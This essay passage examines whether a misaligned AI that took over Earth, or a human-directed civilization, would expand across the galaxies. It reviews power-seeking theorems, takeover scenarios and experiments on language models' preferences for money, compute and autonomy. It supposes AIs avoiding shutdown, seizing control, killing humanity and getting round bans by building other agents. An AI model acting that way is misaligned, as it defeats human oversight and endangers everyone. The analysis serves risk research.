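The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the step from "resources would be useful" to "the AI will take them". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
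- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeeded.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. Anyone who expects an AI to take over has to show that it would lack such scruples or that its other goals would outweigh them.

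The usual answer is that training will produce misaligned AIs. Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees, and that an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. Training has gone wrong in well-known cases, but these involved very simple systems. One agent, for example, learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but little evidence of what a much more powerful AI would do. A later section covers tests of how current models behave.

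Thorstad also criticizes theorems meant to show that AIs will seek power. Turner and colleagues published the best known of these in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states of the world and receives a reward in each. Since nobody knows which states a future AI will value, they shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often each choice is best. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with three states and settle in whichever it likes. If the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of the four states, entering the room is best three times out of four. Under most shufflings, the agent does better by keeping more options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

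Thorstad has three objections:

- The theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to taking resources from others.
- An engineer could defeat the argument by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would then choose Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that all those states are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.
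- Shuffled values say little about an agent's actual values. Someone who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if their values were swapped, but that does not mean they nearly became a robber. Training an AI is also not like shuffling its values at random.

The point about Dreamland also applies to galaxies. A billion extra galaxies would make a vast number of new states possible, but an AI that does not care about the differences between those states has no reason to go there.

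An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), relates more closely to expansion into space. It models a universe divided into regions and an AI whose total value is the sum of the values it places on each region. At every step the AI divides its resources among the regions, and what it spends in one may produce more resources. The AI is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to drain any region whose resources would produce more of what it values elsewhere. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects that this result depends on how the AI weighs one region against another, rather than on what agents in general find useful. He adds that such models describe an AI clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it should not, and that they leave out the choices its designers would make.

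These objections are stronger against the prediction that an AI will take over than against the prediction that it will then expand. The expansion probability, p, applies to an AI that has already taken control, so whatever scruples it had were not enough to prevent that. Expanding into distant galaxies also raises fewer moral problems, since an AI that would never hurt a person could take apart an uninhabited solar system without wronging anyone. But Thorstad's general point still holds that we cannot tell how much an AI will take without knowing what would satisfy it. An AI might seize Earth to achieve its goal, or to keep humans from shutting it down, and then have no use for the rest of the universe.

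Tarsney partly defends the convergence argument, using decision trees in which agents have random preferences over final outcomes rather than rewards in each state. An agent with strictly more options is at least as likely to do well as one with fewer, and in that sense power is a convergent goal. But many options cannot be ranked by how much power they give. For example, an AI facing ten possible outcomes might be able to either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

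| Type of agent | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants help reaching its favorite outcome. No general measure of power can predict both choices. An AI with a satiable goal is like the first agent and might guard its home system and leave distant galaxies alone, while an AI with an open-ended goal would want all of them.

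Tarsney finds the argument more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would want such power unless it was already very well off or the costs were high. An AI that had defeated all human opposition would be close to having it on Earth. But if the AI already had enough, Tarsney's exception would apply, and it might not want more.

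Some critics doubt that a powerful AI would be a single-minded maximizer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an AI judging every action by one score would have far too many possible sequences of steps to evaluate, especially if it pursued something as broad as "resource acquisition". This is a good argument against exhaustive search, but an AI could find a useful plan without searching every one, just as Armstrong and Sandberg did when they worked out a fairly detailed launch program.

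Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an AI with truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way.

Bales and colleagues also repeat the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that what matters is the goals future AIs will actually have, which may not be typical of all possible goals. Companies train AIs to finish tasks and stop, which might give a misaligned AI modest goals. But an AI with modest goals has less reason to take over, so an AI that has seized control of Earth is more likely to have ambitious goals than misaligned AIs in general.

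### Misaligned AIs that would stay near home

Some goals limit an AI's growth directly. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Bales and colleagues add the goal of doing nothing. But an AI with one of these goals would probably not take over the world in the first place.

Other minimizing goals could lead an AI to expand very far. An AI with the goal of minimizing cancer could eliminate it on Earth and then search every reachable galaxy for alien animals that might get it. It would travel as far as a paperclip maximizer, although it might leave lifeless planets alone. Tomasik guesses that minimizers are less common than maximizers and thinks sophisticated AIs may well have both kinds of goals.

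An AI that cares mostly about the near future might settle one galaxy and stop. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe traveling at 80 percent of light speed would take about 3 million years to reach it. Launching a fusion probe takes about 10²¹ joules, and the light of 100 billion stars would supply roughly 10²⁹ times that much energy. But if the AI valued everything 0.002 percent less for each year it had to wait, the delay would reduce the value of that energy by a similar factor. At any higher discount rate, even one probe to Andromeda would not be worth the energy needed to launch it.

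The same AI could still settle the Milky Way, because trips between neighboring stars take only a few years. Even if it discounted the future by 1 percent a year, a five-year trip would reduce the value of the reward by only about 5 percent. It would reach about one galaxy instead of billions. An AI whose goal ended next week would not even build the swarm around the Sun, because building it takes 31 years.

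Programmers could also forbid expansion. Tomasik allows that a ban on colonizing space might survive all of an AI's later changes to itself. Omohundro doubts that such bans would hold. An AI forbidden to change its own code, for example, might build another agent to make the changes. Similarly, an AI forbidden to launch probes could build another agent to launch them, unless its own goals opposed expansion.

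### AIs that kill but do not survive

An AI might also destroy humanity but be unable to survive without it. Killing everyone is easier than also running the power stations, mines and chip factories that the AI needs afterwards. If AI masters intellectual work before robots can do most manual work, there could be a period when an AI can design a deadly pathogen but cannot maintain its own hardware. If it killed everyone during that period, it would stop working before it could send any probes from Earth.

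A sensible AI with long-term goals would wait until robots could replace people, so this outcome requires an AI that misjudges its situation or does not care whether it survives. Developers may make the second case more likely, because they have reasons to train AIs not to value their own survival or their influence on the distant future. A war between AIs could have the same result if it moved too fast for either side to think carefully, because they might destroy the industry they both depended on.

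Tomasik thinks weak AIs would be unlikely to kill everyone. A swarm of assassination drones might cause a disaster, but people in submarines and shelters could wait until the drones ran out of power or parts. Destructive nanotechnology, engineered pathogens, and other technologies on the border with AI are more plausible causes of extinction without expansion into space.

In one of the published models discussed in a later section, the chance of expansion after misalignment is 0.5. The possibility that the AI dies with its victims lowers that figure, but such an AI never has lasting control of the future. If an AI keeps control and maintains its own industry, the chance of at least some expansion should be well above one half, because probes take few resources and both open-ended goals and many satiable ones give it a reason to send them. It is much less certain that such an AI would use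 most of what it could reach.

### How much of the captured matter would compute

The conversion rate, c, depends on what the AI is making. Tomasik points out that paperclips need little computation once they exist, since they just lie there and may last a long time. Setting up factories on very different planets would require flexible intelligence, but simple machines repeating fixed steps could then run them, with a few smarter machines supervising.

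Tomasik expects even a paperclip maximizer to devote "at least a few planets' worth of computing power" to science, technology, strategy and preparation for alien invasion. It might need far more if it had to simulate complex systems in detail, or if it became fixated on a physics question whose answer might lead to vastly more paperclips. It would also need more if it had hostile neighbors, because each side would have to keep up with the other's planning.

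An AI could also value some form of computation. One that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would turn every star it could into a power source for computers, and might save its energy until the universe was colder. Its conversion rate would be very high, though there is no obvious reason for arithmetic to involve suffering.

The following example uses Bostrom's figure of 10⁴² operations per second for a planet-sized computer powered by one star, and assumes 100 billion stars per galaxy. The number of computers in each case is invented.

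| Controller | Galaxies | Computers per galaxy | Total operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI making paperclips | 4.13 billion | 5 | 2 × 10⁵² |
| Smaller civilization using 1% of its stars | 1,000 | 1 billion | 10⁵⁴ |
| AI using half of its stars for research | 4.13 billion | 50 billion | 2 × 10⁶² |

The paperclip maker has about four million times as many galaxies as the smaller civilization but does about a fiftieth as much computing. The research AI has the same galaxies as the paperclip maker but does ten billion times as much computing. If suffering per operation were equal everywhere, the smaller civilization would contain about 50 times as much suffering as the paperclip maker's universe, and the research AI's universe would contain 200 million times as much as the smaller civilization.

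The table leaves out construction, when the paperclip-making AI would need the most intelligence. Suppose the smaller civilization runs its computers for ten billion years, while the AI uses as many computers per galaxy until its factories are built, then drops to five per galaxy. If building takes a few decades at each star, the AI still does far less computing in total than the smaller civilization. If building takes more than about 2,400 years at each star, the AI does more, even if nearly all of its matter ends up as paperclips.

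## Would a human-directed civilization expand to the limit?

Unlike the paperclip maximizer in the previous section, which has a single goal, a human-directed civilization would contain billions of people who want different things. Most of them might be content with a small part of one galaxy, but the civilization could still expand to the limit if a few wanted more and nobody stopped them.

### Modest wants and a few large ones

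Most of what people want for themselves takes few resources by cosmic standards. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, roughly 12 for each person alive, and Bostrom estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. A long life, a big house and good company would take only a small fraction of one star's resources.

Personal wants, unlike other wants, have diminishing returns, so each extra star adds less than the one before. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in the series *Better Futures*, considers people with both kinds of want who become millions or billions of times richer. They satisfy their personal wants first, and nearly everything left over goes to the want whose returns diminish most slowly.

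Suppose a person's satisfaction is

ln(s) + g ÷ 1,000,000,000

where s is the number of stars they use for themselves and g is the number they devote to something open-ended, such as creating happy people. Because of the logarithm, going from one star to two adds as much as going from a million to two million. This person would keep the first billion stars and put every later one into g. If everyone alive received an equal share of the galaxies reachable at 99 percent of light speed, each would own about 50 billion stars, so this person would spend 98 percent of their share on a cause they barely care about.

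Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people might also expand for selfish reasons, such as wanting ever more blissful copies of themselves, galaxies to own as collector's items, or a bigger galactic art installation than a rival's. They doubt that wealth makes people generous. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could yield $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that yield. This is weak evidence about what people would do with a galaxy, but reach (R) hardly depends on what they would do with it, because someone who collects galaxies would take as many as someone who wants to fill them with happy people.

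Many people may have no open-ended wants. If only one person in a million had them, that would still be about 8,000 people, and nobody else would have much use for distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a deal in which a group with ordinary tastes builds its utopia in the Milky Way and a group of utilitarians takes every other accessible galaxy. Both groups get almost everything they could want, even if one is far smaller than the other. The civilization would then expand to the limit, even though most of its members would stay in the Milky Way.

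A majority that cared about suffering in those galaxies might refuse the deal or ask for conditions. If sparing digital minds from pain were cheap, a minority who cared about it could also pay the others to do it. This would lower the suffering fraction (f) without changing reach.

### Thinking it over

People might also wait to decide carefully what to do with the universe. A delay of 10,000 years would put only about 0.0002 percent of the currently reachable galaxies out of reach.

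Careful thought may not take that long. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought. If simulating one brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, Bostrom's planet-sized computer, powered by one star, could run a billion reflections of a million years each for eight billion people in under ten months. Politics could take far longer, but the thinking would not require expanding to a second star.

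It is much less clear that people would end up agreeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare today's moral views to walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten meters, but may not be after a hundred miles. People who extend or redesign their own minds could disagree even more. The essay also suggests that reflection might lead more people to adopt open-ended values, so a long deliberation could end with more people wanting to expand than at the start.

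Some AIs might stay on Earth because of who controls them. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that an obedient AI may belong to a company, a police force or an army, which may oppose settling space or have no mandate to do it. As the title suggests, such an AI might still have to expand into space if it had to defend people against an AI that had already done so.

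### The case against settling space

Some writers think humanity should stay home permanently, or at least for a very long time. Émile Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that settlers would split into many species with different bodies, cultures and religions. No common government could keep the peace among them, so they would always fear one another and often be at war. Torres also expected that, with so many beings in space, someone would run simulations full of minds in agony.

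Whether a government can control its colonies depends on how far away they are. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) reports Kevin Kohler's estimate of how far a government's messages and armies can travel before it loses control. Based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, Kohler concludes that a government could control territory up to about six light-months from its center. Mars is well within that limit, but the nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away.

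The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a broader case in the 2020 book *Dark Skies*. Gottlieb lists six dangers from it:

- Space would offer new reasons and means for war.
- Technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also aim them at it.
- Settlers might drop the restraints that keep dangerous technologies in check on Earth.
- Totalitarian rule would become more likely.
- Humans would diverge into groups alien to each other.
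- New technologies would bring dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Ćirković (2019) replied to Torres in the same journal with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, arguing that aggression and the urge to defend territory come from natural selection. On this view, minds that can copy themselves, have no genes to pass on and have enough room would probably lose those instincts. But groups can fight over incompatible goals without any inherited aggression, and Ćirković concedes that goals and ideologies can cause conflict. The disagreement is then partly about who bears the burden of proof, which Ćirković places on Torres.

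The reply is stronger on how such a war would work. Torres mentions weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take at least ten million years and more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if their mass were converted entirely into energy. Attackers who crossed interstellar space would face defenders with far better supply lines and information, who could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. These points make plunder a poor motive for war, but they don't rule out a war over beliefs.

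Ćirković also objects that if diversity leads to war, then people who redesign their bodies and minds on Earth are a danger too, and they live much closer together than space colonists would. Preventing that would take a repressive world government, which Ćirković considers worse than the risk.

Gottlieb's analysis makes several of Deudney's points look weaker. Bases around the solar system could deflect more asteroids, and sooner, so the total risk of an impact might fall even if deliberate attacks became possible. A dangerous superintelligence would threaten settlers wherever they lived, so moving away from Earth gives them little reason to be careless with it. Gottlieb takes the divergence of human groups more seriously. He tentatively answers yes to the question in the paper's title, partly because separate settlements could survive a disaster that destroyed one of them. A handful of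 settlements would provide that safety, so it is a satiable goal and gives nobody a reason to take four billion galaxies.

Defenders of settlement say much less about the simplest objection, that more minds mean more suffering. Gottlieb accepts this as trivially true, but counts it as a suffering catastrophe only if lives are overall much worse than they would otherwise have been. In one scenario, which Gottlieb takes from Marko Kovic, ten billion people on Earth live about as well as today, while two billion on Venus have chronic lung disease and half a million on Mars are even sicker. Gottlieb thinks most reasonable moral theories would prefer this world to one without the colonies, as long as the colonists' lives are worth living. On a strongly suffering-focused view, the colonies make the world worse even without a war. Ćirković says the good simulations would outweigh the terrible ones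 even for people especially averse to suffering, but on the strong form of the view in Mogensen's paper, they would not.

### Why restraint is hard to keep up

Suppose these arguments persuade most people. Launching probes takes so little energy that a small group could still do it. If n groups are able to launch and each has an independent chance q of doing so, then

chance that somebody launches = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

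If 100 groups each independently had a 95 percent chance of staying home, the chance that at least one would leave is 99.4 percent. Real groups are not independent, and one government could hold all of them back, but the restraint would also have to last. A civilization with a one in a million chance of a launch each year would wait about a million years on average, and that delay would reduce its reach by only about 0.02 percent. To have a good chance of leaving most of the galaxies unsettled, it would have to keep the yearly risk well below one in a billion.

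No human institution has ever been that stable, but AI might make one possible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, describes how a dominant power could have an AI enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of the AI in many places. The original could be reloaded periodically to check that its successors still had the same goals. Two countries could bind each other in the same way by building a treaty into all their military AIs, and that treaty could include a ban on leaving the solar system.

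This would also weaken Kohler's limit on the size of governments, because settlers carrying a copy of the enforcing AI would not need orders from home. The same technology could be used to keep everyone on Earth or to let everyone leave under a common rule against cruelty.

MacAskill's own proposals are more modest. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that new treaties could allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for science. Some restrictions might start only once the space economy reached 1 percent the size of Earth's. MacAskill favors rules that expire unless people renew them, because nobody yet knows how best to use space. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* adds that getting everyone to agree on a period of reflection will be much harder if groups rush to settle space independently. Measures like these could lead settlers to use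 space better, without much changing how much of it they take.

Even if a human-directed civilization chose not to expand at all, an alien species could still settle the galaxies it left empty. Ćirković argues that such a species might be no kinder than humans and could eventually threaten Earth. MacAskill puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent if no civilization from Earth did.

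### Who would end up with most of the galaxies

Groups that want to expand would come to hold most of space because the others stay behind. In Ćirković's example, an AI that wants as many spaceships as possible would easily beat one that wants paperclips if both started with the same resources. Ćirković uses this to argue that absurd goals would die out. But a desire for endless spaceships would spread very well, and it is nearly as absurd as a desire for endless paperclips.

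Competition could also favor people who don't worry about suffering. Suppose two human groups head for the same galaxies at the same speed, but one leaves a thousand years later because it wanted to be sure that none of its programs would suffer. The expansion of space puts almost no galaxies out of the late group's reach during that time, but its rival gets to every galaxy first. The late group could not safely have waited to check its programs until after it had settled, because it might use those same programs to build the settlements.

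Slightly faster ships would solve this problem, as in Sandberg's race between two groups from one solar system. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, a speed advantage of about one part in a million would be enough. Caution is therefore a serious disadvantage only if both groups have already reached the same top speed, which they might have if their technology is mature.

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, collects other reasons to doubt that kind people would lose. Carl Shulman thinks groups with other aims would expand only slightly more slowly than groups that care only about expansion. Paul Christiano argues that competition selects for patience rather than selfishness, because anyone with long-term plans will save, gather resources and protect them. If two groups start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 2 percent a year and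 the other's by 1 percent, the first will have about 19,000 times as much after a thousand years. Christiano expects the patient groups to be more altruistic than average.

Tomasik accepts the argument but notes that humane values have only mild control over the world today, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that selfish people and fanatics can be patient too. The most important decisions might also come too soon for patience to help.

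How long competition lasts depends on how easy it is to defend a star system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about "locusts", groups that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as they can. One reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and guessed that ignoring the locusts might lose about 20 percent of the future's value. If defenders have the advantage, the first owners of stars could keep them indefinitely, unless they gave them away or sold them.

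How people first divide up space could then matter for billions of years. MacAskill compares three ways to do it. If settlers keep whatever they reach first, the groups that are most powerful when the first launches happen get nearly everything. An auction favors the richest, and people with limited wants would probably sell their claims to those who want more. A fair allocation could give everyone a share, but the people who design it might choose bad principles. In all three cases someone gets the distant galaxies, and expansion stays near the limit unless the rules reserve some of those galaxies as wilderness.

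Strong defenses would also protect cruel owners, because nobody could rescue the minds inside a star system that can't be taken by force. The defensive advantage that makes Torres's wars unlikely would make the simulations Torres fears harder to stop.

### Leaving the decision to later generations

A common response to this uncertainty is that nobody has to decide now. If humanity survives, wiser people can work out whether settling space would be good, and stay home if it would not. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine how large it is in this case.

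They think a human-directed civilization is fairly unlikely to forgo settling space. To do so, future people would need better values than ours, better knowledge of what settlement would be like, or more willingness to act on moral reasons. Those people would also have to be good enough in all three respects to give up huge economic gains, and well enough coordinated that no group set out anyway.

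People who met those conditions would probably have settled space fairly kindly. The worst futures mostly belong to controllers who are indifferent or malicious, and they would not stay home out of concern for anyone's suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented values for space settlement:

| Moral view that turns out to be right | Indifferent controllers | Good controllers | Good controllers who can choose to stay home |
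|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 | 100 |

If each moral view and each kind of controller has a 50 percent chance, the average value is −3.75 without the option to stay home and −1.25 with it, a gain of 2.5. Preventing every bad outcome in the table would gain 28.75, so the option delivers less than a tenth of the possible benefit and leaves the −100 outcome unchanged.

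In their more general model, the future's value has a 90 percent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, and the option value is 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centered on zero, the power to cancel every future worse than nothing would be worth about 0.22, or about three times as much. The modeled option is useful, but its value is too small to settle whether human survival is good or bad when most of the harm comes from people who would never use it.

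The option may be worth even less to someone with a suffering-focused view. Later generations could be wise, well informed and unselfish and still decide that a large amount of happiness justifies some suffering. They would then expand, which would be the right choice by their own values.

This kind of restraint also makes the expansion probability (p) a poor guide to total suffering. Imagine that half of all human futures are careful, with a suffering fraction of 1, and half are careless, with a suffering fraction of 9. If all of them expand, average suffering across all futures is 5. If every careful civilization stays home, p falls by half, but that average falls only to 4.5.

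### What people would compute

The conversion rate (c) could be much higher under human direction than under an AI that makes paperclips, because many of the things people might want without limit are computations. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who value simulations of themselves ("self-sims") in proportion to how many there are. Without trade, they spend everything they own on self-sims. They could instead pool their resources to make "consensium", which each of them values only a thousandth as much. Each person would then get a million times as much consensium as they would have had self-sims, and would be a thousand times better off by their own standards. Either way, they use everything they have. If consensium also consists of simulated minds, the trade changes which minds exist but may not change the amount of computation.

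People would also need programs to do their work. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that if digital minds can feel anything, these "tools" could greatly outnumber their owners. They say that a mind built for the sake of its experiences could get orders of magnitude more experience out of the same resources than a tool, which has only as much as its job happens to require. They point out that the human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and only part of that goes to conscious experience.

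Some people would not want computers and would instead leave planets wild, live in biological bodies or own a galaxy just to look at it. They could easily be the majority and still have almost no effect on the total amount of computing. By Bostrom's figures, a star that powers a planet-sized computer supports 10¹⁵ times as much computing as one with ten billion biological humans. If 99 percent of stars went to biological people and 1 percent to simulations, the biological people would account for only about one part in ten trillion of the computing. A few people who want simulated lives can therefore determine how much a civilization computes, just as a few with open-ended wants can determine how far it expands.

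In the previous section's table, a small civilization with computers around 1 percent of its stars did more computing than an AI that made paperclips in billions of galaxies. A human civilization could easily be like that. It would also have more reason than the AI to keep its computers running until the energy ran out, since people who value simulated lives would want those lives to continue.

Other AIs would compute more than this human civilization. The one that uses half of its stars for research would do 50 times as much computing per galaxy. But its computers might mostly run physics calculations that involve no feeling, while the human civilization's computers would mostly run minds.

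## What present AI systems and present space programmes show

Nobody has observed an AI or a human civilization deciding whether to settle a galaxy. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models choose between different amounts of money, computing power or time, and from what people say and do about space today.

### Do models want ever larger amounts?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of possible events and asked which they preferred. The 500 events included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In a further test the events were amounts of some good, such as human lives, and the same curve often fit the answers well:

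value of N units = a × ln(N) + b

where a and b depend on the good. This lies between an open-ended goal and a satiable one, because the value never stops growing but grows ever more slowly.

An AI that valued stars this way would still have a strong reason to expand. Going from one star to the 100 billion in the Milky Way would add 25 units of value (taking a as 1), and going on to 4.13 billion galaxies would add another 22. It would accept up to a 47 percent risk of falling back to a single star to get those galaxies. The satiable AI in the earlier section, whose value is x ÷ (x + 1), would refuse even a one-in-100-billion risk of losing everything for the same gain.

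But the fitted curve is not reliable that far out. The value an AI places on having more of something can look logarithmic over the amounts in an experiment even if it levels off at enormous amounts, and lives are not resources that the AI itself would own.

Gambles are another way to measure the curve. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum and a coin flip that paid either half or one and a half times an average payoff. It recorded how much of the average each model would give up for certainty as that average rose from $10 to $10 million. An agent that values money in proportion to the amount would give up nothing. The first three rows of the table are simple calculations of what different goals imply, and the rest are the paper's measurements.

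| Agent | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Values money in proportion | 0% | 0% |
| Values the logarithm of the prize | 13% | 13% |
| Satiable: x ÷ (x + 1), with x in units of $10,000 | about 0% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
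| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

The four stronger models grow more cautious as the stakes rise, so none of them treats money as a fully open-ended goal. Claude Sonnet 5 comes closest to the satiable agent at high stakes. The other three are harder to classify, because an agent with a logarithmic goal and some savings would also start near zero and climb toward 13 percent. Much larger bets could distinguish a satiable agent from a logarithmic one, since $10 million is tiny compared with the resources of a galaxy.

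It is also unclear whether the caution comes from a goal. People also become more cautious when the stakes are high, and the models may have learned this from human writing or from safety training. Mikaelson and colleagues add that their method cannot distinguish aversion to risk from a low value placed on extra money.

The models also responded to seven realistic stories about things an AI might want for itself, such as computing power, energy and autonomy. Most models chose the option with the higher average. In one story, the AI could either make a fixed share of its decisions without human review or flip a coin that would set the share at 80 or 10 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a sure 34 percent because the coin flip averages 45. An agent with an open-ended desire for autonomy would make that choice, but so would one that treated the question as an arithmetic exercise.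 Claude Opus 5 accepted a sure 14 percent and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake.

Some evidence supports the arithmetic explanation. Older models came closer to the average when they saw both options together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. When the experimenters linked the prizes to a consequence, such as extra processors for the AI or money for a person, 18 of the 20 reliable changes were toward the sure amount. A strong preference for computing power should have made at least some models more willing to gamble.

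### Patience over millions of years

An AI that cares little about the future has no reason to wait for a distant galaxy. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after one to 60 months. For larger models, the choices fit a hyperbolic curve better than an exponential one. On a hyperbolic curve,

value of a delayed reward = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. People tend to discount this way too.

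The shape of this discount curve strongly affects how far an agent would expand. Under hyperbolic discounting with a typical human k of 0.013 per day, a reward three million years away keeps about one fourteen-millionth of its value. The starlight of Andromeda would yield some 10²⁹ times the energy needed to send a fusion probe, so the trip would still be well worth making. An exponential discounter that lost 1.3 percent of value per day would care almost nothing about a reward even five years away.

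Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found values of k below 0.005 in small Qwen models, which makes the models several times more patient than people. The researchers doubt that this patience is stable. In another test, they offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline that only the first could meet. The small model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, even though it would arrive too late, largely because of the order of the options. Only frontier models, such as the Claude family and GPT-5.4, reliably chose the sum that met the deadline.

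Other experiments give more reason for doubt. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices between earlier and later payments did not fit any standard pattern of discounting. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) records a model's explanation that it had estimated how impatient people usually are and answered accordingly. Such explanations can be wrong, but if this one is right, the experiment measured the model's knowledge of human impatience. An AI with goals of its own might be far more patient.

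### From answers to actions

A preference affects the future only if the AI acts on it. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 percent of the time when they could answer freely, but this result covers only what the models said. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models would work toward outcomes they said they preferred, and found that the preferences did not act as incentives. The experiments did not include the newest frontier models.

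*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoided part of this problem by having 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and to favor tasks similar to what they write when left to themselves. These preferences were stronger in more capable models. An AI would not need a galaxy's resources to do interesting work, but one that wanted as much of it as possible would have an open-ended goal.

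Direct tests of resource-seeking have found little of it so far. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) put frontier models in charge of a simulated computer system and tested for power-seeking, including taking more resources than the task needed. After correction for grading errors, the estimated rates ranged from zero to about 5 percent, depending on the model. The test detected every case in which models were explicitly told to seek power, so it would probably detect obvious attempts.

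Mazeika and colleagues found more mixed results in models' stated preferences. Models moderately favored outcomes in which AIs gained power without coercion or AIs like themselves spread. The larger models generally disliked gaining power by force. An AI with those preferences might never seize Earth, but it might willingly settle empty planets if someone else put it in charge.

The strength of an AI model's preferences can depend on irrelevant details. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments and found that all of them were averse to risk. But changing an option's position in the list, or adding a clearly worse option, changed how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. An AI that planned for billions of years would need much steadier goals than these.

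### Training models to want less

Developers may be able to deliberately make an AI's goals more satiable. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last, so that a misaligned AI would rather accept a modest payment from humans than gamble on a takeover.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach models a goal of this kind, in which the value of x dollars is

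−e^(−0.01x)

This goal is satiable in the strict sense because its value can never rise above zero. The value is −1 with no money and already −0.00005 with $1,000, so an agent with this goal would gain almost nothing from a second $1,000 or a second galaxy.

Researchers wrote a short description of a cautious character and trained four open models to behave as if that description were always in their prompt. The models became more cautious with money, and in the two Gemma models the caution carried over strongly to computing time. All four also became more likely to prefer short-term rewards. If an AI trained this way later escaped control, that side effect could also limit how far it expanded into space.

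It is much harder to know whether such training would hold at cosmic stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on small imaginary bets, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, far more than the reachable universe contains. Before training, the model chose the safe option about 2 percent of the time at these stakes, almost as an agent with an open-ended goal would. Afterward it did so 39 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the training method, so even the best method left a large minority of risky choices.

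Training most AIs to have satiable goals could also make the average AI a worse guide to the one that takes over. Suppose 70 percent of AIs are trained to have such goals, and each of them is a tenth as likely to seize power as each of the others. The remaining 30 percent would then account for 81 percent of takeovers, so tests on ordinary models could badly underestimate how many resources an AI would seek after taking over.

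### What people say about going to space

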